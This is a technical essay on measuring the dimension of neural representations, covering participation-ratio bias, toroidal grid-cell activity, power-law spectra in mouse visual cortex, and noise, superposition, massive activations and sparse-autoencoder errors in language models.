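Neuroscientists often use the *participation ratio*, which measures linear dimension. If $\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\dots$ are the variances along the principal components, it is

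$$\gamma=\frac{\left(\sum_k\lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k\lambda_k^2}.$$

If $D$ directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the participation ratio $\gamma$ is $D$. Variances of 8, 1 and 1 give $100/66\approx1.5$, because one direction has most of the variance. The four-term circle has a participation ratio of 4. With 4096 coordinates and an unlimited sample, noise raises the ratio to about 6 if $\sigma=0.5$ and 16 if $\sigma=1$.

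Small samples bias it downwards. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, trace the problem to repeated indices in the sums behind the formula. The denominator is, up to scale, the average squared inner product over all pairs of centred activations. That average includes each activation paired with itself, and these pairs have unusually large inner products. They are a share $1/n$ of all pairs, so they inflate the denominator most when $n$ is small. A similar error arises from pairing a coordinate with itself, if the recorded coordinates are a sample from a larger population. To a first approximation,

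$$\frac1{\gamma_{\text{naive}}}\approx\frac1\gamma+\frac1n+\frac1p.$$

When the true value is 50 and $p$ is very large, the usual formula gives about 25 from 50 activations. Chun and colleagues correct the numerator and denominator by averaging only over distinct activations and distinct coordinates. If each input has two recordings with independent noise, they also multiply values from different recordings so that the noise averages out.

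On simulated data with a true dimension of 50 and a noise variance of 0.2, the corrected estimate was close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes. It was also tested on brain recordings and on the language model Llama 3. The Llama 3 data were the 4096-coordinate activations at the last token of each of 483 sentences, in nine languages. With only 48 sentences per language, the usual formula gave values that were much too low. These values could not have exceeded 47, since 48 centred points span at most 47 dimensions. The corrected estimate changed little as the number of sentences varied.

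The corrected ratio also estimates intrinsic dimension when applied within small neighbourhoods. Chun and colleagues simulated activations whose coordinates were random sine functions of a $d$-dimensional latent value plus noise, a case of the latent metric space model. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.3, TwoNN's estimates were far too high, while the corrected ratio approached $d$ as the neighbourhoods shrank. The method requires at least four points in each neighbourhood, and its noise correction needs the two recordings of every input.

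## What do brain recordings show, where the noise is real?

When an animal sees the same picture twice, its neurons respond differently each time. Neuroscientists can therefore measure noise by repeating a stimulus, which makes brain recordings the closest real case to the latent metric space model. The match is imperfect. The model's noise is independent in every coordinate and equally large everywhere, but a neuron's count of spikes (the brief electrical pulses it signals with) usually varies more when it fires faster, and arousal and movement change the activity of many neurons at once.

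### Why grid cells should form a torus

Each grid cell in the rat's entorhinal cortex fires when the rat is at any of many places on the floor, which form a hexagonal pattern. The patterns of cells in the same group, or *module*, have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to each other. If the rat moves by one full period of the pattern, every cell in the module returns to its earlier firing rate. The module's activity therefore depends only on the rat's position within one repeating tile, a rhombus. Leaving the rhombus through one edge is equivalent to entering through the opposite edge. Joining one pair of opposite edges makes a tube, and joining the tube's ends makes a torus.

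So the right latent space for a module is a torus rather than the floor. Some coordinate must distinguish any two latent values, but places on the floor one period apart produce the same activity.

A simple model also explains why the torus should span six linear dimensions. Three waves whose directions are 60 degrees apart add up to a hexagonal pattern, so let the firing rate of cell $j$ at position $x$ be, apart from a constant,

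$$\sum_{i=1}^{3}\cos\left(k_i\cdot(x-x_j)\right),\qquad k_2=k_1+k_3.$$

The vectors $k_i$ set the directions and spacing of the waves, and $x_j$ is the cell's shift. Each cosine is a weighted sum of $\cos(k_i\cdot x)$ and $\sin(k_i\cdot x)$, with weights that depend only on the cell, so all the cells combine the same six functions. The intrinsic dimension is still 2, because the angles $k_1\cdot x$ and $k_3\cdot x$ determine $k_2\cdot x$.

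### Finding the torus

In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) looked for this surface in recordings of 7,671 neurons from three rats. They identified six modules of grid cells and kept between 65 and 149 cells from each, leaving out those that also responded to the direction of the rat's head. They smoothed each cell's spikes over time, sampled the firing rates every 50 milliseconds and discarded moments when the rat was nearly still. From the rest, they took the 15,000 moments with the most activity, rescaled the cells to equal variance and projected the data onto the first six principal components. Finally, they reduced the data to 1,200 points, favouring those in dense neighbourhoods.

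The noise in such data is large. The smoothing amounts to averaging over about 0.18 seconds, and a cell firing at random 10 times a second fires fewer than two spikes in that time on average. Its estimated rate has a standard deviation of about 75% of the true rate. PCA reduces the noise by combining many cells, and Gardner and colleagues found they needed this step to demonstrate the torus firmly.

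They identified the shape with persistent homology (strictly, persistent cohomology, which gives the same result here). The method tracks the connected pieces and holes in the cloud as the distance scale grows, and gives each one a bar from the scale where it appears to the scale where it disappears. Long bars usually reflect the shape of the cloud, while short ones usually result from random sampling. A torus has one connected piece, two independent loops (one around the central hole and one around the tube) and one enclosed cavity, so it should produce four long bars. A sphere has one piece and one cavity but no loops.

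In the open enclosure, all six modules produced the four bars of a torus. The bars were longer than any that Gardner and colleagues obtained from 1,000 shuffled datasets, in which they shifted each cell's spikes in time by a random amount. Shifting preserves each cell's firing but destroys the coordination between cells. The researchers call this test a heuristic, because the statistics of such bars are not well established. A sphere with two loops attached would give the same counts, so they also assigned every moment a pair of angles on the supposed torus. Most cells fired around a single location on it. In five of the six modules, position on the torus predicted a cell's activity better than the rat's position on the floor did, even though the researchers inferred the torus position from the other cells.

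Gardner and colleagues selected cells whose maps of the open enclosure repeated with the same spacing and orientation. The activity of a group of such cells has to trace a torus as the rat explores, so finding one there is less surprising than it sounds. The stronger evidence comes from conditions where this selection doesn't ensure a torus. On a raised track shaped like a wagon wheel, the cells' maps lost their strict periodicity, but the torus remained. Between the enclosure and the track, the cells' preferred locations on the torus moved by an average of only 31.5 degrees, compared with 135.8 degrees when the researchers shuffled the cells.

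During sleep, when there was no movement to track, the torus also appeared in five modules in REM sleep and in four in slow-wave sleep. One of the modules without a torus in slow-wave sleep showed one when the analysis included only its 69 "bursty" cells, which fire in rapid bursts. The module without a torus in either kind of sleep had only 72 cells, which may have been too few.

Later work supports the idea that connections between the cells create the torus and that the environment only moves the activity along it. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* describes a torus in the grid-cell activity of head-fixed mice running on a wheel, so the activity had more dimensions than the behaviour. Guardamagna, Hermansen and colleagues (2026) report in *Toroidal topology of grid-cell activity precedes spatial navigation during development* that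 the torus appears before young animals begin to navigate.

The torus depends on timing and noise. In *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) argue that rhythmic brain activity is key to its appearance, though shifting spikes by about 100 milliseconds had little effect on how torus-like the data were. In simulations republished in a *Correction* (2025), they added Gaussian noise to 1,200 points on an ideal torus. As the noise increased, their measure of the torus's clarity followed an S-shaped curve, changing little at first and then dropping steeply.

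These results describe grid cells, not the whole entorhinal cortex. Grid cells made up 8% to 26% of the neurons in each recording, and Gardner and colleagues analysed one module at a time because they expected the combined activity of several modules to have more dimensions. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* also reanalyses their rat recordings and describes a three-dimensional torus for cells that responded to both position and head direction.

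### Do distances match the floor?

Two surfaces can both be tori even if one stretches distances unevenly. In the three-wave model, a short step $\delta$ across the floor changes the activity by a squared distance proportional to

$$\sum_{i=1}^3(k_i\cdot\delta)^2=\tfrac32\lVert k\rVert^2\lVert\delta\rVert^2,$$

where $\lVert k\rVert$ is the common length of the three vectors. The right-hand side depends on the length of the step but not its direction. An ideal hexagonal grid is therefore locally stationary, and the theory predicts an isometry, up to scale, between the tile and the manifold. A grid stretched in one direction would not have this property.

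Sansford and colleagues looked for an isometry in one of Gardner and colleagues' open-field recordings, which had about 150 cells (the coordinates) and $n \approx 15{,}000$ moments (the points). Although $n$ was much larger than the number of coordinates, $\log n$ was only about 9.6. They linked each point to its nearest neighbours, measured the shortest paths through the links, and compared their lengths with those of the shortest paths between the rat's positions.

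Sansford and colleagues measured the lengths of physical paths in three ways: as ordinary distances on the floor, within one rhombus after moving every position into it, and within that rhombus when paths could leave through one edge and re-enter through the opposite one. The third measure gave clearly the best straight-line fit to path lengths through the neural activity. The relationship curved at the longest distances, which they attribute to errors in estimating the rhombus.

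This supports the isometry but doesn't establish it. The rhombus came from the neural data, which gives the joined-edge version an advantage over ordinary floor distance. Noise can also make the fit look better than it should. If noise dominates the short links, they all have similar lengths, and a path's length mostly reflects its number of links. That number could grow steadily with floor distance even if the activity stretched some parts of the tile more than others. The match should also fail on the wagon-wheel track, where the cells' patterns were distorted relative to the floor.

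### Ten thousand neurons in the visual cortex

Recordings from the mouse visual cortex seem to be evidence against a low-dimensional manifold. For *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019), Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues recorded about 10,000 neurons while mice viewed 2,800 natural images, each at least twice. Ordinary PCA would mix responses to the images with noise, so the researchers used the repeats to separate the two.

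Suppose that $v$ is a principal component from the first showing, and that $x_i^{(1)}$ and $x_i^{(2)}$ are the centred activations for image $i$ in the two showings. The estimated signal variance along $v$ is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left(v\cdot x_i^{(1)}\right)\left(v\cdot x_i^{(2)}\right).$$

Each factor is the response to the image plus noise. If the noise in the second showing is independent of everything in the first, it averages out of the product. But noise in the first showing can tilt $v$ away from the best direction. The method treats anything that doesn't repeat with the image as noise, including changes in arousal that might have a low-dimensional structure of their own.

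The signal variance of the $k$-th component fell roughly as $1/k$, even after Stringer and colleagues removed the similar power law in the images. According to *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, the linear dimension of these responses rose with the number of stimuli, from about 30 for 32 images or gratings to around 1,000 for the 2,800 images. A larger set of images might therefore have revealed more dimensions.

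Other species show similar spectra. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* found an exponent near 1 in monkeys, but from only 166 neurons. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* found a power law in brain scans of people viewing natural scenes.

### Why a smooth code needs a steep spectrum

Variance that falls as $k^{-\alpha}$ never reaches zero, so no finite number of linear dimensions contains the whole response. The exponent $\alpha$ still limits the intrinsic dimension if the code is smooth, meaning small changes in the stimulus cause proportionately small changes in the activity.

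A counting argument gives the limit. Suppose the stimuli have $d$ latent coordinates and the principal components correspond to waves over the latent space, with slower waves first. The number of waves with frequency up to $w$ grows like $w^d$, so the $k$-th component has a frequency of about $k^{1/d}$. Taking a derivative multiplies a wave's amplitude by its frequency and its variance by the frequency squared. The total squared rate of change is therefore proportional to

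$$\sum_k k^{-\alpha}\,k^{2/d},$$

which is finite only if $\alpha>1+2/d$. If $\alpha$ is smaller, fine details dominate the response, and tiny changes in the stimulus can cause disproportionately large changes in the activity.

A smooth code with one latent dimension thus needs an exponent above 3, and one with two needs an exponent above 2. Either can still occupy infinitely many linear dimensions, because its variances shrink without reaching zero. Stringer and colleagues confirmed that stimuli with fewer dimensions gave larger exponents. For natural images the exponent was about 1.04, which a smooth code can have only if it has more than 50 latent dimensions. A low-dimensional manifold can therefore have high linear dimension, but it can produce a spectrum this shallow only if the code is not smooth.

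The bound depends on the far end of the spectrum, where the signal is weakest. In *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex*, Pospisil and Pillow (2025) developed new estimators for this problem and found that two exponents describe the mouse data better than one. The variance of the later components falls faster than Stringer and colleagues had suggested, which makes the representation substantially lower-dimensional. This faster decay also weakens the argument for a large $d$. For example, a final exponent of 1.5 would allow a smooth code with five latent dimensions.

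### Simple causes, many linear dimensions

Common neural response patterns can produce high linear dimension without any noise. Many neurons respond most to one value of a stimulus and less to values further away, following a bell-shaped *tuning curve*. *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds* (De and Chaudhuri, 2023) proves that for neurons like these, the number of components needed to capture a fixed share of the variance grows at least exponentially with the number of features the neurons encode.

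If each feature is circular and each tuning curve has a standard deviation of a tenth of the circle, De and Chaudhuri's formula implies that capturing 95% of the variance takes 5 components for one feature, about 700 for four and about 600,000 for eight. Neural activity can therefore have a high linear dimension even when it varies smoothly with only a few features. The activity of grid cells in one module needs only about six components because each cell's firing field is wide compared with the repeating tile of the grid.

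In *High-dimensional neuronal activity from low-dimensional latent dynamics*, Schmutz, Haydaroğlu and colleagues (2025) simulated a network in which the cause is even simpler. The neurons sit on a ring, and all their inputs depend on two numbers that trace a circle over time. Each neuron is fully on when its input is positive and off otherwise. In a large network, the variances of the components come in equal pairs, proportional to $1, \tfrac19, \tfrac1{25}$ and so on. This is a power law with exponent 2, even though a single angle determines all the activity.

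This code is rough, since its exponent of 2 is below the lower limit of 3 for a smooth code with one latent dimension. Neurons switch abruptly as the angle changes, and the squared distance between two activity patterns is proportional to the change in angle, so distance grows as the square root of that change. With many neurons and no noise, the two-neighbour method of estimating intrinsic dimension would return 2 for this closed curve.

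More generally, Schmutz and colleagues conjecture that when neurons apply a function $\max(0,x)^q$ to random weighted sums of the latent coordinates, and the latent values are spread evenly over a $d$-dimensional sphere, the exponent is

$$\alpha=1+\frac{2q+1}{d}.$$

Simulations with small $d$ agree with this. An exponent of 2 could come from either on-off neurons ($q=0$) with $d=1$ or ReLU neurons ($q=1$) with $d=3$, so the spectrum alone does not determine the latent dimension. But under the same formula, an exponent of 1.04 requires $d$ to be at least 25, however abruptly the neurons switch.

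To look for such causes in real data, Schmutz and colleagues recorded about 19,000 neurons at a time in mice. They trained a network to predict 1,000 neurons from 500 others through a small number of latent values, followed by a single nonlinear step. For responses to stimuli, the two groups of neurons came from different repeats, so only activity related to the stimulus could help. They then counted how many latent values were needed to reach 95% of the variance that the best model could explain:

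| Condition | Nonlinear model | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Moving gratings | 5.5 | 13.9 |
| No stimulus | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Natural images | 93.9 | 48.0 |

These are linear dimensions of the neurons' inputs, so they can exceed the intrinsic dimension. For gratings, the nonlinear model clearly gives a simpler description. With no stimulus, it barely improves on the linear model, so this case only weakly supports the claim that nonlinear neurons explain the high dimension of activity without a stimulus. For natural images, the linear model's dimension is lower only because that model explains less of the variance. Schmutz and colleagues had only a few thousand training examples per session, and they caution that a better model might find a low-dimensional description of the responses to natural images.

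### How much of the dispute is about definitions?

Perich argues that findings of low-dimensional and high-dimensional brain activity may not conflict, because studies often measure different quantities. The ring network, for example, has an intrinsic dimension of 1 and a participation ratio of 3. Two components capture 81% of its variance and nine capture 95%, but no finite number captures all of it. The choice of measure also matters for shallow spectra. If 1,000 components have variances $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13$ and so on, the participation ratio is only 34, but capturing 90% of the variance takes 473 components. *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity*, by Wang, Mai and colleagues, reports that the participation ratio in zebrafish levels off as more neurons are included. The spectrum still follows an approximate power law, so the levelling off doesn't mean that a few components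 contain all the activity.

Differing definitions of dimension explain only part of the variation in these results. Stringer and colleagues disagree with Pospisil and Pillow about the same quantity, the rate at which signal variance falls in the mouse visual cortex. Schmutz and colleagues used the same measure for gratings and natural images and got values that differ by a factor of 17.

That difference suggests that early studies may also have found so few dimensions because they used narrow tasks and stimuli, which Perich says are typical of laboratory work. He points out that activity in the motor cortex has more dimensions when animals perform a broad range of movements than when they only reach from point to point. He expects both linear and intrinsic dimensions to be higher than the early experiments indicated. An estimate from a narrow set of inputs may therefore reflect the experiment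 more than the brain area, and can't show that all of the area's activity lies near one low-dimensional manifold.

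## What counts as noise in an artificial network, and does it fit the theory?

Unlike a mouse's visual cortex, a language model produces essentially the same activations each time it receives the same input. Chatbots give varying answers mainly because they choose each new token partly at random, after computing the activations for the text so far. The AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, traces the remaining differences to rounding. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum on a computer, and the order can depend on how many requests a server is processing together. If the server handles the same requests together again, the results are identical.

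Repeating the input therefore reveals almost no noise, and $\sigma$ is practically zero if the latent value stands for the whole input. Noise appears only when we pick a smaller latent space, such as the days of the year, and treat everything else that affects the activation as random. So noise matters mostly for the claim about single concepts, and its level depends on which concept and texts the researcher chooses.

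### Everything except the concept

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, writes this division as

$$x = s(z) + \eta(\xi),$$

with slightly different symbols. Here $z$ is the value of the concept, $s(z)$ is the matching point on the concept manifold, and $\xi$ is everything else about the input. "The picnic on 4 July was a washout" and "Invoices are due by 4 July" share a date, but they differ in subject, tone, grammar and the position of the date in the sentence. All of these differences go into $\eta$.

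The concept's own part of an activation can vary too. In Modell and colleagues' version of the linear representation hypothesis, each concept has a strength as well as a value, because a date, for example, can be central to a text or barely mentioned in it. Varying the strength moves the point towards or away from the origin, which turns a loop into a cone. Modell and colleagues remove this effect by rescaling the concept's part of each activation to length 1, which requires isolating that part first.

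Researchers can also keep $\eta$ small through their choice of inputs. Modell and colleagues' loop of dates came from inputs like "1st January", with no other text, and their loop of colours came from one template with different colour names inserted. In such inputs $\eta$ is nearly constant, and PCA removes a constant when it subtracts the average. These clouds show that the network has a loop for the concept, but they don't reliably show how visible the loop is in ordinary text.

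For ordinary text, averaging many activations with the same $z$ reduces the noise, provided that $z$ and $\xi$ are independent, as Modell assumes. If they are dependent, the average approaches $s(z) + \mathbb{E}[\eta(\xi)\mid z]$ instead of $s(z)$. Texts that mention December also tend to mention Christmas, so the average for December will contain some of the network's representation of Christmas, even with many more texts. Modell's test used the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books. Styles changed over those decades, so the curve for time may partly reflect changes in style.

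### How much other concepts interfere

Superposition limits how much other concepts interfere with reading a given one. Suppose each concept has a unit vector as its direction in a layer with 4096 coordinates. A later layer can estimate a concept's strength by taking the inner product of the activation with that concept's direction. Every other active concept adds an error equal to its own strength times the inner product of the two concepts' directions.

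In high dimensions, random directions are nearly perpendicular, as are Hall and colleagues' random points. With 4096 coordinates, the typical overlap between two random directions is $1/\sqrt{4096}=1/64$, or about 0.016. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) finds the same $1/\sqrt p$ scaling in toy models trained to store many more features than their $p$ dimensions.

Finding that two concepts have nearly perpendicular directions is therefore weak evidence that the network arranged them that way. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers reported that certain unrelated concepts have perpendicular directions, and others then pointed out that random concepts do too in high dimensions.

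If $k$ other concepts are active, each with strength 1, their errors have random signs and partly cancel, leaving a total of about $\sqrt k/64$. That is 0.16 for 100 concepts and 0.49 for 1,000, compared with a signal of 1. Without cancellation, the errors from 100 concepts would add up to $100/64\approx1.6$, which is larger than the signal.

A hundred nearly perpendicular contributions of length 1 have a combined length of about 10, ten times the length of the concept's own part. This corresponds to a noise level of $\sigma = 10$ in the theory, on the scale where the concept's coordinates have a typical size of 1. Projecting onto the right four dimensions would leave noise of about $10\sqrt{4/4096}\approx0.31$, so a loop of radius 1 would still be visible.

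Those four dimensions are hard to find. In the theory, noise spreads evenly over all directions, so the signal stands out by its variance. In a language model, each of the other concepts can have as much variance along its own directions as the concept of interest, so PCA on ordinary text won't necessarily rank the days of the year above anything else. To find a particular concept, researchers need to know its value for each input so that they can average activations or run a regression, as Gurnee and colleagues did for character counts.

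### Related concepts interfere systematically

The estimate of $\sqrt k/64$ assumes random overlaps. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show that this assumption can fail when concepts tend to occur together. For example, two concepts that always appear with the same strength, $f_1=f_2$, can both be stored in a single dimension with weight $1/\sqrt2$ each. Reading out the first then gives $\tfrac12f_1+\tfrac12f_2=f_1$, which is correct even though half of it comes from interference.

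They looked for this effect in small autoencoders trained on Wikipedia text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage, and the network had to compress this list and rebuild it. In a network that compressed the list to 1,000 numbers, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle, and words like "Christmas" and "summer" lined up with the months they occur with. The presence of "December" therefore helps the network reconstruct "Christmas". PCA on just the twelve month entries of the raw lists also gave a circle, so correlations in the text are enough to produce one.

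The arrangement also depended on training. Words clustered by meaning when the network had only 200 numbers to represent them. With 800, the clusters weakened, but they returned when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Language models often train with weight decay, but these autoencoders handled only lists of words, so they show only what could happen in a language model.

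*Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, in which a model makes concepts overlap because they are related. Only the incidental kind behaves like the theory's noise. Structural interference depends on the concept's value, so it changes the shape of the manifold instead of blurring it, and averaging over more coordinates or more texts will not remove it.

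### Massive activations

In many language models, a few coordinates take enormous values at a few token positions. These values, called *massive activations*, arise in early layers and cause later tokens to attend to those positions, often regardless of the text's content.

One such coordinate can ruin the theory's guarantee. Let $\Sigma(z)$ be the covariance of the coordinates when the functions vary and the latent value stays fixed. Suppose it describes independent coordinates, 4,095 with variance 1 and one with variance 1,000. The total variance is 5,095 and the largest single variance is 1,000, so the ambient intrinsic dimension $p_{\mathrm{int}}$ falls from 4,096 to about 5. For a million activations, the error expression $\sqrt{\log n/p_{\mathrm{int}}}$ rises from 0.06 to 1.6, which is too large to be useful for cosines. The theorem uses the smallest $p_{\mathrm{int}}$ in the sample,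 so one affected token is enough to cause this.

If the huge value is the same for every draw of the functions, it is part of the mean and does not affect $p_{\mathrm{int}}$. It still weakens the guarantee for inner products, because Sansford and colleagues' error bound is proportional to the average squared size of a coordinate, including its mean.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much variance these values account for. In the middle layers of nine models, the first principal component accounted for 69% (Gemma-2-9B) to 99.9% (Qwen-2.5-7B) of the variance. In GPT-2 it accounted for 97%, so the participation ratio is at most 1.07. Yet only 1.4% of the tokens had unusually large activations. PCA would make this layer look almost one-dimensional, mainly because the first component separates a few unusual tokens from the rest.

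Massive activations also distort the usual measure of an SAE's quality, the share of variance it fails to explain. If $w_1$ is PC1's share of the variance, then

$$\text{total unexplained share} = w_1\times(\text{share along PC1}) + (1-w_1)\times(\text{share outside PC1}).$$

SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the score is close to $1-w_1$ times the unexplained share of the remaining variance. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1.

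They also found that the atoms that seem most important are often artifacts of a particular training run. They ranked atoms by how much the model's predictions worsened when they set an atom's weight to zero. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 atoms had no close match in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 atoms chosen at random.

This happens because a TopK SAE can build PC1 in infinitely many ways. Let $v$ be the direction of PC1 and $u$ any direction perpendicular to it. The atoms $\cos\theta\,v+\sin\theta\,u$ and $\cos\theta\,v-\sin\theta\,u$, with equal weights, add up to a multiple of $v$ because the parts along $u$ cancel. Each training run can learn a different $u$ and $\theta$. Removing one atom of the pair leaves an uncancelled component along $u$, which damages the model's predictions and makes the atom look important.

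A penalty on the size of the weights favours a single atom along $v$ over the pair, because the pair needs a total weight $1/\cos\theta$ times as large. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty for GPT-2, the share of top-50 atoms that matched between runs rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or error.

Delisle and Tan also trained SAEs on activations with PC1 removed, then added it back to the reconstruction because the language model needs it. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 atoms that matched between runs from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Across the whole dictionary, only 44–68% of atoms matched. The error outside PC1 fell by 34% for Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% for the other eight models, and the SAEs still failed to reconstruct 11–28% of the variance there. Massive activations therefore explain why the top-ranked atoms were unreliable but account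 for little of what SAEs fail to reconstruct.

Dropping a few tokens sometimes sharply reduces the share of variance held by the first principal component (PC1). Removing the first token of each text cut PC1's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it stayed at 99.7%. PC1's share also varies by layer. In Pythia-1.4B, it was about 94% in the middle of the network but only 11% in the final layer.

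### Do SAE errors look like random noise?

A natural place to look for noise is the part of an activation that an SAE can't reconstruct. If an activation contained noise spread evenly over thousands of directions, a few dozen atoms could capture little of it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves an upper bound on how much they could capture when the atoms are at right angles to each other. With 4,096 directions and 64 active atoms, the bound is 31% of the noise's squared length, so most of the noise would end up in the reconstruction error.

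The error of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can contain structure that the SAE failed to learn, so it is not necessarily all noise. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on about 247,000 activations from two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They used linear regression to predict each SAE's error from the original activation. The regressions explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vectors and 70% to 95% of the variance in their squared length.

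Being able to predict the length of an SAE's error from the activation is stronger evidence of structure than being able to predict the error vector. Any noise in an activation is part of that activation, so if the signal occupies only some directions, a linear map can read the noise off the others. But Gaussian noise with the same $\sigma$ everywhere has nearly the same length at every token, and no linear function of the activation can predict the small deviations. The real errors are predictably longer for some tokens than others, and larger SAEs mostly have large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

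Massive activations probably don't explain these results. Engels and colleagues left out the first 200 tokens of each text, and Delisle and Tan found that the total error and the error outside PC1 are nearly equal for the SAE collections they used.

Engels and colleagues then separated the part of the error that regression could predict from the remainder, which they call nonlinear error. The nonlinear error looks more like noise in some respects. Its length was harder to predict, and for middle layers its size stayed roughly constant as SAEs grew. They also trained a new SAE on each part and found modest differences. The SAE for nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the predictable part, and its atoms were slightly harder to interpret.

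But the nonlinear error affects the model's predictions. Adding it back to the SAE's reconstruction improved them roughly in proportion to the amount added, which would not happen if the error were irrelevant noise.

Wes Gurnee found that SAE errors harm a model's predictions more than random changes of the same length. Later work by others compared SAE errors with changes in the direction from one real activation to another, and the gap disappeared. By this measure, SAE errors are more like differences between real activations than like random noise.

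The apparent amount of noise also depends on the SAE. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares general-purpose SAEs for Gemma-2-9B with ones trained only on clinical text. The specialised SAEs left a smaller error on clinical text, and linear regression could predict less of that error. So at least some of what the general SAEs missed was learnable structure, and the error of any one SAE is an unreliable estimate of the noise in a layer.

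### The theory's assumptions, one by one

The table gives the position for a single concept in a language model, with everything else in the text treated as noise.

| What the theory assumes | Does it hold? |
|---|---|
| The noise has mean zero over the whole cloud | Yes, after subtracting the average activation |
| The noise does not depend on the concept's value | No, if other concepts tend to accompany particular values |
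| Different data points have independent noise | Plausible for separate texts, but not for tokens from one text |
| Every data point has the same noise level | Not for SAE errors; untested for the rest |
| The noise has equal variance in every coordinate and is independent between coordinates | No |
| Extreme values are rare | No, in layers with massive activations |
| The coordinate functions behave like independent random draws | Untested |

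Tokens from the same text share a subject and a style, so the inner product of their noise is positive on average instead of zero. This makes the tokens look more alike than their concept values alone would. Sampling one token per text avoids the problem.

Unequal noise levels can change which points are neighbours. If points $A$ and $C$ have noise variance 0.5 and $B$ has 2, noise adds 2.5 to the squared distance (divided by $p$) between $A$ and $B$, but only 1 to that between $A$ and $C$. If the true values are 0.5 for $A$ and $B$ and 1 for $A$ and $C$, the noisy ones are 3 and 2, so $C$ wrongly appears closer to $A$ than $B$ does.

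Equal variance across coordinates matters less. If the noise has participation ratio $\gamma$, the inner product of two independent noise vectors has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt\gamma$ times their average squared length. For noise spread evenly over 4096 coordinates, that factor is $1/64$. Delisle and Tan's figures allow a rough comparison for Llama-3.1-8B. After PC1, the next 64 principal components hold 31% of the remaining variance, whereas an even spread would give them 1.6%, so $\gamma$ is at most about 630 for this part of the activations. Any one concept probably accounts for little of this variance, so nearly all of it counts as noise, and the factor is at least about $1/25$. The averaging still works, but less well than it would if the noise were spread evenly over all 4096 coordinates.

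Extreme values are a bigger problem. Sansford and colleagues' inequality depends on the fourth power of $K$, which measures how heavy the tails are, so doubling $K$ means the same guarantee requires about 16 times as many dimensions. Dropping the affected tokens or removing PC1 may restore light tails, but this depends on the model.

The assumption about random functions is the hardest to check, but the most basic conclusion doesn't need it. For fixed functions, the average

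$$\frac1p\sum_{j=1}^pX_j(z)X_j(z')$$

is already a kernel, and its manifold is the set of noise-free activations itself, up to scale and rotation. If these activations vary continuously around a circle of latent values and never repeat, they form a loop, however the coordinates depend on each other. The random draws are needed to predict the manifold's geometry from a simple kernel, for example to argue that it should preserve distances.

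Training the same network many times from different random starts would provide actual draws and a way to estimate $\Sigma(z)$, but nobody appears to have done this for a language model. Comparing random halves of a layer's coordinates would not test the assumption, because the halves would agree perfectly even if every coordinate were a copy of one function.

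## Do all of a language model's activations lie near one low-dimensional manifold?

Neighbour-based estimators usually give a dimension between 5 and 40 for the activations in a language model's layer, while PCA often needs more than a thousand components to capture 90% of their variance. These results are compatible in principle, because a curved 20-dimensional manifold can span thousands of linear dimensions. But neither result shows that such a manifold exists, and both depend heavily on which activations researchers include.

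### How many components PCA needs

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) gave language models complete sentences, collected the activations at chosen words, and counted the principal components needed to explain a given share of the variance. Each cell below gives their counts for 50% and 90%.

| Model | Coordinates | First layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
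| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 373 / 1,722 | 240 / 2,051 | 35 / 1,119 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 404 / 1,772 | 310 / 2,279 | 41 / 1,550 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 216 / 1,129 | 8 / 794 | 11 / 611 |
| BERT-Base | 768 | 123 / 461 | 100 / 451 | 88 / 446 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 391 / 1,952 | 1 / 1 | 96 / 1,925 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 184 / 835 | 1 / 1 | 9 / 452 |

If activations were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, it would take about 3,690 principal components to capture 90% of their variance. In Llama's middle layer it takes 2,051, so the activations there are far from evenly spread but not close to any low-dimensional flat subspace. In the final layer, 35 components capture half the variance, but reaching 90% takes another 1,084. With such a long tail, the apparent linear dimension depends mostly on the chosen threshold.

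The entries of 1 coincide with massive activations. Li and Subramani found values of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen-2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama. Llama also has massive activations, but mainly at a special token that marks the start of the text. That token is not a word, which probably explains why it did not affect their counts. GPT-2 has no such token by default, so the first word of the text takes its place. When Delisle and Tan dropped the first position, the first component's share of GPT-2's variance fell from 97% to 4%.

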